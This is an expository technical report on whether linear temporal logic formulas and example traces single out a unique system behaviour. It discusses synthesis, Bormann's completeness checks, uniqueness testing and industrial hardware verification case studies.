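# Do Temporal-Logic Specifications and Example Traces Determine What a System Is Meant to Do?

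## What would it mean for a formula or a trace to fix a system's behaviour?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how things change over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about concurrent programs, and engineers use it to state what circuits, communication protocols and controllers must do while they run. An engineer can write an LTL formula that every run of a system must satisfy. She can also give examples of recorded runs, each listing which inputs arrived and which outputs followed, perhaps marked as good or bad. Usually she has one behaviour in mind. The question is whether the formula, the examples, or both together single out that behaviour, or whether several different systems match them.

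### Traces and formulas

A trace is a sequence of sets, one for each step. Each set contains the basic facts, called atomic propositions, that are true at that step, and all other propositions are false. The running example has two propositions, an input r that is true when a request arrives and an output g that is true when the system issues a grant. The trace {r, g}, {}, {r, g} records a request granted at once, an idle step, and another request granted at once.

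LTL extends ordinary propositional logic with operators that look forward along a trace. The truth conditions, as Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, give them, run as follows:

- A proposition p is true at step i if p belongs to the set at step i. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) work as usual.
- X φ ("next") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
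- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, so φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ, so φ holds now and at every later step.

A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at the first step.

This report repeatedly uses three formulas about requests (r) and grants (g). G(r → g) requires a grant at every step with a request, but permits grants at other steps too. G(r → F g) requires a grant at the same step as each request or later, with no deadline, so one grant can satisfy any number of earlier requests. G(r ↔ g) requires grants at exactly the steps with requests, so it forbids both missed requests and extra grants. From strongest to weakest, the formulas are G(r ↔ g), G(r → g) and G(r → F g), and any trace that satisfies one also satisfies the weaker ones.

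### Finite and infinite traces

A controller or a bus has no natural last step, so the standard semantics of LTL uses infinite traces. Nobody can record an infinite run step by step, but some infinite runs have a finite description. *Languages with Decidable Learning* (2023) uses the name "lasso" for a trace made of a finite prefix u followed by a finite part v that repeats forever. One lasso can have several descriptions. For example, the infinite word babaabbaabb… can be described with u = bab and v = aabb, or with u = baba and v = abba.

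Evaluating a formula on a lasso takes only finite work. Whether an LTL formula is true at a step depends only on that step and the steps after it, and the step that follows the end of v has the same future as the first step of v. The finite word uv is therefore enough, as *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) points out. For example, X φ is true at the last step of the loop if and only if φ is true at the loop's first step.

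Plain finite traces are harder to interpret because they can be either of two things. The first is a completed run, with nothing after the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi work out what LTL means in this case in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. X φ is false at the last step, whatever φ is, since there is no next step. Some familiar formulas also change meaning. Over infinite traces, G F g requires infinitely many grants, but over completed finite traces it requires only a grant at the last step, as does F G g. The meaning of G(r → F g) changes less, since every request must still get a grant by the last step.

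A finite trace can also be the beginning of a run that is still going on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, note that the field has no agreed semantics for LTL on finite strings, and they describe a three-valued scheme for prefixes. A formula is true of a prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if every infinite continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. (Their own proposal splits "inconclusive" into "possibly true" and "possibly false".) Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue for this way of thinking whenever the system keeps running after the observation stops.

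The two-step trace {r}, {} has a request in the first step and nothing in the second. It violates G(r → F g) if it is a completed run, but it is inconclusive if it is a prefix, because the grant may still come. So before anyone can use a finite trace as evidence for or against a formula, they have to know whether it is a completed run or a prefix.

### Systems as functions from inputs to outputs

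A trace records one run, but a system has to respond to every sequence of inputs that the environment might produce, without knowing what comes next. The natural way to describe its behaviour is as an input-output function, a rule that gives the output at each step from the inputs received so far.

Bansal, Namjoshi and Sa'ar (2020), in *Synthesis of Coordination Programs from Linear Temporal Specifications*, represent such functions as labelled trees, an idea that goes back to Pnueli and Roni Rosner. The nodes of the tree are all the finite input histories. The root is the empty history, and each node has one child for each possible next input. With r as the only input, every node has two children, "request" and "no request". A function labels each node with an output, and every way of labelling the tree corresponds to exactly one deterministic program. In the version used here, the label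 on a node is the output at the step when the last input of that history arrives, so the root needs no label. A trace is a single path down the tree with its labels filled in. The first three levels below the root contain fourteen nodes in total, and a three-step trace labels three of them.

Whether the output may depend on the current input affects which formulas a system can guarantee. Bansal and colleagues mainly assume that it may not (a Moore machine), and mention an analogous formulation in which it may (a Mealy machine). Under the Moore convention, the only way to guarantee G(r → g) is to grant at every step, since a request might be arriving, and no function guarantees G(r ↔ g). Everything below uses the Mealy convention.

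A labelled tree is infinite, so engineers need a finite form, such as a Mealy machine. A Mealy machine has a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that maps the current state and input to the next state, and an output function that maps the same pair to an output. One state is enough to compute "grant exactly when there is a request". Computing "grant one step after each request" takes two states, one for "a request arrived at the previous step" and one for "no request arrived then". Different machines can compute the same function, for instance when one has redundant states, so the comparisons that follow are between functions. Some functions have no Mealy machine. For example, the rule "grant every request, and also grant at every step whose number is prime" is definite but needs unbounded memory.

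A function realises a formula if every run it produces satisfies the formula, whatever the inputs. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) uses sets to define the same condition for machines. The specification is a set of infinite input-output sequences, and a machine realises it if all the machine's infinite runs belong to that set. Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of such a machine. Finkbeiner and Klein trace this problem back at least to Alonzo Church.

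Realising a formula is much more demanding than finding a trace that satisfies it, because the system must satisfy the formula whatever the inputs. F r is true of many traces, but no system realises it, because the environment may never send a request. G(g ↔ X r), which requires a grant now exactly if a request arrives at the next step, is unrealisable for a different reason. Exactly one output sequence satisfies it for every infinite input sequence, but no function can produce that output, because each grant would have to depend on the next input.

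### From traces to a formula, and from a formula to a function

A designer's example traces can leave a system's behaviour undetermined in two separate ways. The traces may fit more than one formula, and more than one function may realise even the right formula.

The table shows the gap between traces and formulas in the running example. Each row is an infinite trace that repeats the given loop from the first step onwards.

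| Loop, repeated forever | G(r → g) | G(r → F g) | G(r ↔ g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r, g}, {} | true | true | true |
| {g} | true | true | false |
| {r}, {g} | false | true | false |
| {r} | false | false | false |

A designer who gives only the loop {r, g}, {} as a good example has not chosen among the three formulas. If she adds {g} as another good example, she rules out G(r ↔ g). If she then marks the loop {r}, {g} as bad, she also rules out G(r → F g), leaving only G(r → g) of the three. But LTL has infinitely many other formulas. One of them, r → g without the G, constrains only the first step and agrees with G(r → g) on all four rows.

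Suppose now that the designer wrote G(r → g) herself, and nobody doubts that it is the formula she meant. The formula still puts no condition on a step with no request. A function that copies r to g realises it, as does one that grants at every step, and one that grants each request and then grants once more at the following step. In the tree, the formula fixes the label of every node whose last input is a request and leaves every other label free, so infinitely many functions realise it, even when the formula itself is certain. G(r ↔ g) fixes every label, and only the copying function realises it.

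In *Synthesizing Functional Reactive Programs*, Finkbeiner, Piskac and colleagues (2019) distinguish a specification, which is an arbitrary relation between input sequences and output sequences, from a deterministic system, which links exactly one output sequence to each input sequence. This distinction also affects what a "good" trace means. Two infinite traces with no requests, one with a grant at every step and the other with no grants, can both be good as evidence about the formula, since G(r → g) allows both. But they contradict each other as records of what the intended function does, because no function gives two outputs after the same inputs.

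Less trivial formulas can leave this freedom too. Finkbeiner and Klein specify an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients, with three conditions: never grant both clients at once, eventually grant each request by client 1, and eventually grant each request by client 2. They show two machines that satisfy all three. One issues a grant only when a request is open. The other always grants the resource to one of the clients, starting with client 1 and switching when the other client requests it. If neither client ever makes a request, the first machine never issues a grant, while the second grants the resource to client 1 forever.

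Whether that is a problem depends on what the designer wants. It isn't one for a designer who doesn't mind unrequested grants. According to Finkbeiner and Klein, synthesis appeals largely because the developer can concentrate on what the system should do and leave the program to work out how. The program has to pick one machine in any case, and bounded synthesis, one of the methods they present, can find a machine with the fewest states. But if the designer had a particular function in mind, there is no reason to expect the smallest machine to compute it.

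### Safety and liveness

How much a finite trace can reveal about a formula depends on the kind of requirement the formula expresses. The standard distinction is between safety ("something bad never happens") and liveness ("something good eventually happens"). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction its usual formal definition, which treats a property as a set of infinite traces. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix with no continuation that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

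G(r → g) is a safety property. The bad thing is a step with a request and no grant, and nothing later can undo it. G(r ↔ g) is also a safety property, with an unrequested grant as a second kind of bad thing. G(r → F g) is a liveness property because one grant at the next step answers all outstanding requests, however many there are. Alpern and Schneider give "guaranteed service" as an example of liveness.

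Amjad and colleagues show that no finite prefix can settle whether G(r → F g) is true or false. Any prefix can continue with requests forever and no grants, which makes the formula false, or with grants forever and no further requests, which makes it true. A monitor for this formula will therefore report "inconclusive" at every step for as long as it runs. This isn't the case for every liveness property, since F g is also one and the first grant makes it permanently true. For G(r → g), a finite prefix can refute the formula but never confirm it, because the next request might go unanswered.

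Many requirements combine a safety part with a liveness part. In the formula φ U ψ, the safety part is that φ doesn't fail before ψ happens, and the liveness part is that ψ does happen. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits this way. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those in S but outside P. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite prefix had no continuation in L. All its continuations would lie in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S as the smallest.

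Functions are easier to refute than formulas, because any infinite trace that a function does not produce has a first step at which the output is wrong. The set of infinite traces a function produces is therefore always a safety property, even if the formula the function realises is not. For example, one function might grant each request after exactly ten steps and another after exactly a hundred. Both realise G(r → F g), which no finite prefix can refute, but a trace of eleven steps that begins with a request is enough to tell the two functions apart.

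### When labelled traces identify a formula

Learning theory has two notions of when a set of example traces is enough to determine a formula. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) defines both. Each starts from a class of candidate formulas and a set of traces labelled positive or negative. A formula is consistent with the labels if it is true of the positive traces and false of the negative ones.

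A **characterising set** (or teaching set) for a formula is a set of labelled traces consistent with that formula and, up to logical equivalence, with no other formula in the class. A learner is any procedure that takes a finite set of labelled traces and returns a consistent formula from the class, if there is one. Given a finite characterising set for a formula, every learner therefore returns that formula or an equivalent one, regardless of how it chooses among consistent formulas.

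A **characteristic sample** for a particular learner is a set of traces, labelled correctly for the target formula, from which that learner returns the target. The learner must still return the target when any further correctly labelled traces are added. Other formulas may also be consistent with the sample, but the learner does not return them.

Whether a set of labelled traces characterises a formula depends on the class of formulas allowed, as an example from ten Cate and colleagues, rewritten with r and g, shows. The target is g ∧ X g, a grant at the first step and another at the second, over completed finite traces. The trace {g}, {g} is labelled positive, while {}, {g} and {g}, {} are labelled negative. These three traces form a characterising set if the class contains only formulas built from r and g with X and ∧. They no longer do if the class also allows ∨, because (g ∧ X g) ∨ r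 has the same labels on all three traces but is also true of every trace where r holds at the first step.

Suppose a learner always returns a shortest consistent formula from the class that includes ∨. The target has four symbols. Every shorter formula misclassifies at least one of the three traces, as does every formula of the same length that isn't equivalent to the target. Adding more correctly labelled traces can't make any of those formulas consistent. The three traces are therefore a characteristic sample for this learner, although a learner with different preferences could return (g ∧ X g) ∨ r from the same traces.

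Every finite characterising set is a characteristic sample for every learner, but the converse is false, as the example shows. Whether a finite characterising set exists depends on which operators the class allows. Someone who relies on a characteristic sample instead has to know which learner will be given it.

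## When does a formula leave only one function, and how can that be checked?

A synthesis tool returns a single machine, and its answer doesn't reveal whether there was a choice. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* gives an example with the arbiter from the previous section, whose clients are now two processes. The core formula states the arbiter's three conditions, with requests r₁ and r₂ and grants g₁ and g₂:

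G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

Three synthesis tools, Acacia-Bonzai, BoSy and Strix, return the same machine for this formula, one that ignores requests and alternates forever between granting access to process 1 and process 2. The machine is correct because it never issues two grants at once and no request waits longer than one step. But if only process 1 ever requests access, half of all steps still go to process 2.

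The formula has many solutions, even though all three tools return the same round-robin machine. The two machines of Finkbeiner and Klein described earlier are also solutions, and neither of them alternates between g₁ and g₂ when there are no requests, as the round-robin machine does. The tools presumably agree because the round-robin machine is simple. Two short example traces are enough to steer synthesis to a more sensible arbiter, and extra formulas also help, but the designer first has to notice that the formula allows more than one.

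### Comparing two copies of the system

Engineers who verify hardware face the same problem, but they start with a circuit and a list of temporal properties that it satisfies, and want to know whether the list would expose every possible error. One older method injects errors into the circuit and checks whether some property then fails. *Complete Functional Verification*, Bormann's doctoral dissertation (2009), points out that this gives no guarantee about errors that nobody injected, and develops a criterion that doesn't refer to any particular circuit. Bormann's slides for a talk, also titled *Complete Functional Verification*, define a set of properties as complete if any two circuits that fulfil it are sequentially equivalent. This means that the circuits produce the same outputs whenever they receive the same inputs, so they compute the same input-output function.

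The criterion leads to a check that uses nothing beyond LTL. Let φ(i, o) be the specification, with inputs i and outputs o. Make a second copy, φ(i, o′), that has its own outputs but shares the inputs. Then test whether the following formula is true of every infinite trace over i, o and o′:

φ(i, o) ∧ φ(i, o′) → G(o ↔ o′)

With several outputs, o ↔ o′ means that the copies agree on all of them. To run the test, a program searches for a trace that satisfies φ(i, o) ∧ φ(i, o′) ∧ F ¬(o ↔ o′), which is an ordinary satisfiability problem. If such a trace exists, there is also one in the form of a lasso, which the program can print as a finite counterexample.

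G(r ↔ g) passes. The first copy requires g to equal r at every step and the second requires g′ to equal r at every step, so g and g′ are always equal. G(r → g) fails, and the following two traces show why. Both have no requests:

- {}, {}, {}, {}, … (no grant at any step)
- {g}, {}, {}, {}, … (one grant at the first step)

Both satisfy G(r → g) and have the same inputs, but their outputs differ at the first step. The arbiter formula also leaves more than one function, since it allows an idle arbiter to grant g₁ or nothing.

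Claessen's *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007) presents a similar analysis, which Bormann says originated independently of his own. It also works without a design, and looks for "forgotten cases", situations in which the properties don't constrain some output at some step. An engineer can then decide whether a property is missing. Bormann also describes a variant for engineers who have a circuit. They can replace one of the two copies of φ with the circuit, and the check then looks for outputs that the properties allow but the circuit doesn't produce. If the circuit satisfies the properties, this variant gives the same verdict as the check with two copies of φ, because any two output sequences that match the circuit's also match each other.

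Taken literally, the criterion is too strict for most real designs, and Bormann himself says it "requests a bit much". A bus protocol typically specifies at which steps the data lines carry valid data. At other steps their values don't matter, and designers prefer to leave them open because the best choice depends on power use and chip area. Bormann therefore lets the engineer declare a condition v for when an output is valid, and the two copies have to agree on that output only at steps where v is true in at least one of them. The engineer can likewise declare which input differences the circuit should ignore.

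With this refinement, G(r → g) can pass as well. If the designer declares that grants matter only at steps with a request, the conclusion to prove becomes G(r → (g ↔ g′)), which follows because both copies grant every request. So whether a formula is complete depends partly on which differences the designer cares about. In the refined check, she writes down which differences to ignore, and the check reports any others as gaps.

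Neither version of the check shows whether the remaining function is the intended one. Both G(r ↔ g) and G(r ↔ ¬g) pass, although the second describes a system that grants exactly when there is no request. Bormann concedes that his method misses an error if the engineers misread the informal specification in the same way when designing the circuit and when writing the properties.

### One function, but two traces

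Bormann's one-sentence criterion compares circuits, whereas the two-copy formula compares traces. The two can give different answers. Consider this formula:

(g ∨ X r) ∧ X G ¬g

The formula requires a grant at the first step or a request at the second, and it forbids grants from the second step on. The traces {g}, {r}, {}, {}, … and {}, {r}, {}, {}, … both satisfy it, because each has a request at the second step and no grants from then on. They have the same inputs but different outputs, so the two-copy check fails.

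Yet only one function realises the formula. The system's first output can't depend on whether a request will follow. If the system withholds the grant and no request comes, the formula is false whatever happens afterwards. The system can therefore satisfy the formula for every input sequence only by granting at the first step and never again. The formula is complete by the criterion about circuits.

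The check sometimes raises a false alarm, but it never misses a second function. If two different functions realise a formula, their outputs differ after some input history, and any infinite continuation of that history gives a pair of traces on which the check fails. In the example, the designer could write g ∧ X G ¬g instead, which has the same single realisation and passes the check.

A formula that passes the check allows at most one function, and possibly none. G(g ↔ X r), the unrealisable formula from the previous section, passes because it allows only one output sequence for each infinite input sequence. This is less of a danger in hardware verification, where engineers also prove the properties on an actual circuit, so they know a realisation exists.

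| Formula | Output sequences allowed for one infinite input sequence | Functions that realise it | Two-copy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(r ↔ g) | always one | one | passes |
| G(r → g) | often more than one | infinitely many | fails |
| (g ∨ X r) ∧ X G ¬g | one or two | one | fails |
| G(g ↔ X r) | always one | none | passes |

*On Dependent Variables in Reactive Synthesis* (2024) uses a related, step-by-step notion of dependence. An output variable is dependent if, at every step of a satisfying trace, the earlier steps and the current values of the other variables fix its value. In the paper's example, two traces both have the input y true at the third step, but the output x is true in one and false in the other. The output x still counts as dependent on y because the traces already had different values of y at the second step.

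Requiring every output to depend on the inputs in this way rules out G(g ↔ X r), where the first grant depends on a request that hasn't arrived yet. But it doesn't remove the false alarm for (g ∨ X r) ∧ X G ¬g. The two traces for that formula differ in their first output even though they have the same first input and no earlier steps.

### Deciding uniqueness exactly

An exact test has to consider which outputs leave the system able to satisfy the formula whatever inputs come next. One way to do this is to use tree automata, which can read the labelled trees from the previous section, where each tree represents one function. A tree automaton starts at the root, passes a state down to each child, and accepts or rejects the tree as a whole. For every LTL formula, there is a tree automaton that accepts exactly the trees in which every infinite path satisfies the formula, and these trees represent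 the functions that realise it. The test then has two stages.

1. Find out whether the automaton accepts any tree. If it does, the standard algorithm produces one with a finite description, a Mealy machine M. This stage is just synthesis.
2. Build a second automaton that accepts every tree except the one M computes. It follows a path down the tree, keeps track of M's state, and looks for a node whose label differs from M's output. Combine the two automata so that a tree has to satisfy both, and find out whether any tree does.

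If no tree satisfies both, M computes the only function that realises the formula. Otherwise the second stage produces another machine, and the designer can look at the shortest input history on which the two machines' outputs differ.

The first stage also limits which functions a formula can single out. Every realisable LTL formula has a realisation that a Mealy machine can compute, so if there is only one realisation, a Mealy machine computes it. The earlier function that also grants at every prime-numbered step has no Mealy machine, so no LTL formula, however long, can single it out.

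Finkbeiner and Klein describe a game-based synthesis method that gives a more direct version of the test. It translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, which has exactly one run on each trace and accepts or rejects the trace according to which states recur forever. It then turns the automaton into a game. At each step the environment chooses an input and the system responds with an output, and the system wins a play if the automaton accepts the resulting trace. The winning region is the set of positions from which the system can force a win, and any function that realises the formula must keep the play inside it.

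One can test for uniqueness by examining every position in the winning region that the play can reach without leaving it. If exactly one output stays in the region each time the system has to move, only one function realises the formula. If two outputs stay in the region at some reachable position, the system can choose either and still win, so at least two functions realise the formula.

For (g ∨ X r) ∧ X G ¬g, withholding the grant at the first step leaves the winning region, because the environment can then send no request. Granting at the first step stays in the region, and after that the only safe output is no grant. The system never has a choice, so the test gives the correct result, a single function. In the arbiter game, by contrast, if no request arrives at the first step, the arbiter can grant g₁, g₂ or neither and still win.

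In the worst case, the exact test takes far more computation than the two-copy check, which needs memory polynomial in the length of the formula. The exact test takes doubly exponential time, as synthesis does, and no algorithm can avoid this in general, because a uniqueness test can be used to decide realisability. Given any formula φ, we can add a new output p and write a combined formula that allows the system two options. It can either set p at the first step and keep every output off afterwards, or keep every output off at the first step, never set p, and satisfy φ from the second step on. The first option always works, but the second works only if φ is realisable. The combined formula therefore has exactly one realisation if and only if φ has none, and Finkbeiner and Klein report that deciding whether φ has one is 2EXPTIME-complete.

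### Fixing an output without defining it

In G(r ↔ g), the formula r is an explicit definition of the output. It mentions only inputs, and it is true at exactly the steps where g is true. A formula can also fix an output without supplying such a definition. Take the formula

g ∧ G(g ↔ X ¬g)

which requires a grant at the first step and then at every other step. If the steps are numbered from 0, the grants fall on the even ones. The formula passes the two-copy check, because both copies grant at step 0, and if they agree at one step they also agree at the next. Logicians call this an implicit definition of g.

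An explicit definition would be an LTL formula about r alone that is true at exactly the even steps. No such formula exists, because in the input sequence with no requests, every step has the same future, so any LTL formula about r has the same truth value at every step. In first-order logic, a theorem of Evert Beth's guarantees that everything with an implicit definition also has an explicit one, but LTL has no such guarantee.

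A designer therefore can't judge whether a formula is complete by looking for a clause of the form "g if and only if some condition on the inputs". In the alternating formula, the value of g at one step determines its value at the next, like the state of a two-state machine.

A second output can provide this kind of memory for the first. Suppose the system should grant requests that arrive at even steps and ignore all others. With an additional output h that alternates, the formula

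h ∧ G(h ↔ X ¬h) ∧ G(g ↔ (r ∧ h))

fixes both outputs. Without h, no LTL formula about r and g has the desired behaviour as its only realisation. The reason is that a given LTL formula cannot distinguish n idle steps from n + 1 once n is large enough. Suppose the desired function realises some formula about r and g, and choose a large even n. Change the function in one case only: when the first request comes after exactly n + 1 idle steps, it behaves from then on as it would have done after n. It now wrongly grants that request, but the formula can't tell the new runs from correct ones, so the changed function realises it too. Whether LTL can single out a function may therefore depend on which signals the formula is allowed to mention.

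### Checking circuits of industrial size

For a large circuit, even the two-copy check is hard to run in one piece. Bormann's solution is to restrict the form of the properties and then split the check into many small ones. Each property describes one operation of the circuit, such as a read request or a processor instruction. In LTL it has the form

G(start ∧ input → output ∧ Xᵗ end)

If the circuit starts in a certain state and receives certain inputs, it produces certain outputs and reaches a certain end state t steps later. One of his examples is an interface between a processor and a memory chip. A read from a new memory row takes nine steps, and a write to the row already open takes two. Both operations start and end in the same state, so either can follow the other. A register called last_row records which row is open.

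The engineer supplies the properties and a graph that shows which operation may follow which. The completeness checker then tries to show that every input sequence gives rise to a chain of operations, starting from a reset, and that the chain leaves no freedom in the outputs. It runs four kinds of test:

- The case split test takes each operation and checks that, once it has finished, every permitted input fits at least one of the operations that may come next. A failure usually points to a forgotten operation.
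- The successor test compares two copies of the circuit that have just completed the same operation with the same inputs. If some next operation applies in one copy, it must apply in the other.
- The determination test, also on two copies, checks that each operation fixes every output for the whole period it is responsible for, and that these periods leave no gaps between one operation and the next.
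- The reset tests do the same for the first link of the chain, which has no predecessor.

Bormann illustrates the successor test with an operation that ends in an idle state. Two operations can follow it, one if an internal counter is above zero and the other if it is zero. If no property fixes the counter's value at the end of the first operation, two circuits that satisfy all the properties can receive the same inputs and then carry out different operations.

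If all the tests succeed, induction along the chain shows that the properties are complete. The two copies agree after the reset. If they agree up to the end of one operation, the case split test shows that there is a next operation, the successor test shows that it applies in both copies, and the determination test shows that its outputs are the same. Each test covers only one operation and its possible successors, so the checker never has to analyse the whole specification at once.

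Splitting the check this way creates new false alarms because the case split test ignores the outputs that the next operation will produce. Suppose a protocol requires the processor to keep its request active while the interface isn't ready. If an engineer repeats that rule among an operation's input conditions, the test reports missing properties for processors that break the rule, even though the protocol excludes them. Bormann advises leaving out such redundant conditions.

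### Evidence from industry

Bormann reports that engineers had used the method for nearly ten years, on processors, bus interfaces, memory controllers and telecommunications circuits. Experienced engineers completely verified 2,000 to 4,000 lines of circuit code per person-month on average, with a record of 8,000, though he notes in his slides that becoming an expert may take two years. He also thinks the method probably finds all errors in a circuit description. He was not a neutral observer, since the work began at Siemens and Infineon and continued at OneSpin Solutions, which sold the method as "Gap Free Verification", and patents or patent applications cover some of the ideas. He states that the opinions in the dissertation are his own, not the company's.

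A report from a customer is therefore more useful. *Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs*, by Baranowski and Trunzer, describes how Bosch applied the method to a family of signal processors for cars. The engineers wrote the expected behaviour of about 80 instructions into a table of about 260 rows and 60 columns, and a program translated the table into operation properties. They found about 50 problems in the table and another ten in the informal descriptions of parts such as stacks and interrupt queues. Most were gaps, such as a missing specification of how an instruction affects some output.

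The design team had already tested the processors by simulation, and the implementations were fairly mature. Even so, formal verification found nine bugs, eight of which affected all five processor variants. The project took seven person-months. A full verification run for one variant took about five hours, including one hour for the completeness check. Baranowski and Trunzer don't say how many of the nine bugs they would have found without that check, so the bug count is evidence for the method as a whole. The 50 or so problems in the table suggest that a specification can leave many outputs open even when professional engineers set out to make it complete.

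The Bosch figures also suggest that a complete specification, one that fixes every output at every step, can be about as long as the design it describes. A typical processor in the family has about 20,000 lines of circuit code, and the properties and constraints generated from the table also come to about 20,000 lines. The table is far more compact, so the engineers didn't write all of this by hand. Still, needing such a long specification weakens the usual case for synthesis. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* similarly argues, about the arbiter, that a designer who has to encode the machine she wants in LTL has much less reason to use synthesis.

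### Mining a complete specification

Specification mining automatically generates formulas that describe an existing system, usually from recorded traces. In *Complete Specification Mining*, Martino, Riener and Fey call a set of formulas functionally complete for a design if every realisation of the formulas is sequentially equivalent to that design. They argue that traces are practically never enough to generate such a set, except for very specific designs, because the information needed to record all possible behaviours grows very fast with the size of the circuit.

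Their method works from the circuit description instead. A program enumerates formulas from a small grammar, a filter removes redundant ones, and a model checker keeps those that are true of the circuit. The formulas are written in CTL, a temporal logic that can quantify over possible futures, but they all have a form that LTL can express as G(L → X P). Here L is a combination of current signal values and P is the value of one signal at the next step.

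Martino and colleagues tried this on a counter with no inputs, three latches (one-bit memory cells) and one output. The program found 22 formulas in less than ten seconds. They used the formulas to fill in a truth table for each signal, built a new circuit from the tables, and confirmed that it was sequentially equivalent to the original.

The experiment shows that mining can recover a complete description in at least one case, but that case is an especially easy one. A system without inputs has only one run, so a single infinite trace describes its whole function. The counter's three latches allow at most eight states, so the run must return to an earlier state within eight steps. A nine-step trace that records the latches would have given the same information, which makes this counter one of the "very specific designs" for which traces are enough. A circuit with 20 inputs and 30 latches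 has up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of input and state, and the experiment does not show how well mining would work on a circuit of that size.

The final equivalence check is also weaker than the definition requires, because it shows that one realisation of the 22 formulas matches the original, and functional completeness requires every realisation to match. If a truth-table row had been empty, the synthesis step could have filled it correctly by luck, and the check would still have succeeded. Formulas of the form G(L → X P) also don't constrain the initial state. A counter that starts from a different number satisfies them too, so they determine the output only if something else fixes the starting values of the latches.

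## How many functions can fit the same formula and the same traces?

Some incomplete formulas allow far more functions than others, but a uniqueness test shows only whether a formula allows exactly one. The formula G(g ↔ X g), which requires a grant at every step or at none, allows exactly four functions. The first output fixes all later ones and can depend only on whether a request arrives at the first step. The system can therefore always grant, never grant, grant forever only if the first step has a request, or grant forever only if it doesn't. G(r → g) and G(r → F g) each allow infinitely many functions, so comparing them by number requires restricting the count, either to the first few steps or to machines with limited memory.

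### Counting the first T steps

Call the number of steps the horizon, T. Let |I| be the number of input letters and |O| the number of output letters, where a letter is one combination of truth values, so that n propositions give 2ⁿ letters. There are |I|ᵗ input histories of length t. A function chooses one output letter for each history, and no choice restricts any other. The number of functions up to horizon T is therefore

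|O| to the power (|I| + |I|² + … + |I|ᵀ)

With r as the only input, g as the only output and T = 3, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 functions, one for each way to label the top three levels of the tree. A formula or a trace reduces the number of functions by fixing some of the 14 labels.

In one trace, the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 0, 1, where an input of 1 is a request and an output of 1 is a grant. This trace fixes the labels of three histories: (1), (1,0) and (1,0,1). The other eleven labels stay free, which leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 functions. Seven of the eleven belong to histories that begin without a request, and the trace gives no information about them.

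The formula G(r → g) fixes the label of every history that ends in a request. Seven of the 14 histories do, so the other seven labels stay free and 2⁷ = 128 functions remain. Adding the trace only halves this to 64, because two of its three outputs are grants that the formula already requires. The third shows that the system doesn't grant after 1,0. Without the formula, the trace would divide the number of functions by eight.

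G(r ↔ g) fixes all 14 labels and leaves one function, which also fits the trace.

The formula G(r → F g) rules out no functions at this or any other finite horizon, because a function can do anything in the first three steps and still answer every request made in them by granting at every step from the fourth on.

This last result assumes that the three steps are a window on a longer run. If every run ends after exactly three steps, G(r → F g) does exclude some functions, and a short recurrence counts the rest. Let aₙ be the number of ways to label the remaining n levels when no request is outstanding, and bₙ the number when one is. At the end of the run, a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0, since an unanswered request makes the formula false. Before that:

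- aₙ = 2aₙ₋₁ × (aₙ₋₁ + bₙ₋₁). If the next step is idle, the system may grant or not, and nothing is outstanding afterwards. If a request comes, a grant answers it and withholding the grant leaves it outstanding. The two inputs lead to separate branches, so the numbers multiply.
- bₙ = (aₙ₋₁ + bₙ₋₁)². Whichever input comes, a grant clears the outstanding request and no grant leaves it.

This gives a₁ = 2, a₂ = 12 and a₃ = 504, so 504 of the 16,384 functions remain. If the run might end after any of the three steps, the system has to grant each request in the step it arrives, and only the 128 functions that satisfy G(r → g) remain.

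These numbers grow fast with T. At T = 4 there are 30 histories and about a billion functions, of which 32,768 satisfy G(r → g). At T = 10 there are 2,046 histories, and a ten-step trace fixes the labels of only ten. Adding signals has a similar effect. The arbiter for two clients has four input letters and four output letters, which makes 84 histories at T = 3 and about 4 × 10⁵⁰ functions. The rule against granting both clients at once excludes one of the four output letters, leaving 3⁸⁴ functions, or about 10⁴⁰. The two rules requiring that every request eventually get a grant exclude none of these.

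### Counting with a bound on memory

The other way to get a finite number is to count only functions that a small machine can compute. A Mealy machine with two states, A and B, and start state A is a table with four entries, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry gives an output and a next state, so it has four possible values, and there are 4⁴ = 256 tables. They compute only 148 different functions:

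- In 64 tables, both entries for A lead back to A. The machine never reaches B, so it behaves like a machine with one state.
- In 48 of the remaining 192, A and B give the same outputs. It then makes no difference which state the machine is in, and again one state would do.
- In the other 144, the machine can reach B, and A and B respond differently to at least one input. Two such machines compute the same function only if they are identical up to the names of the states. With A fixed as the start there is nothing to rename, so these tables compute 144 different functions.

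One-state machines compute four functions (copy r, grant only when there is no request, always grant, never grant), and 144 + 4 = 148.

Of these, 26 realise G(r → g). Two need only one state. One copies the request, and the other always grants. The others need two states. Both states must grant on a request, so their outputs must differ at idle steps, and there are two ways to do this. At least one transition out of A must lead to B, so there are three options for the transitions out of A. There are four for those out of B, which gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 functions.

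The trace adds only one fact, that there is no grant at the idle second step, and this excludes exactly half of the 26 functions. The 26 form pairs whose outputs are opposite at every idle step and the same at every other step. Exactly one function in each pair fits the trace, so 13 remain.

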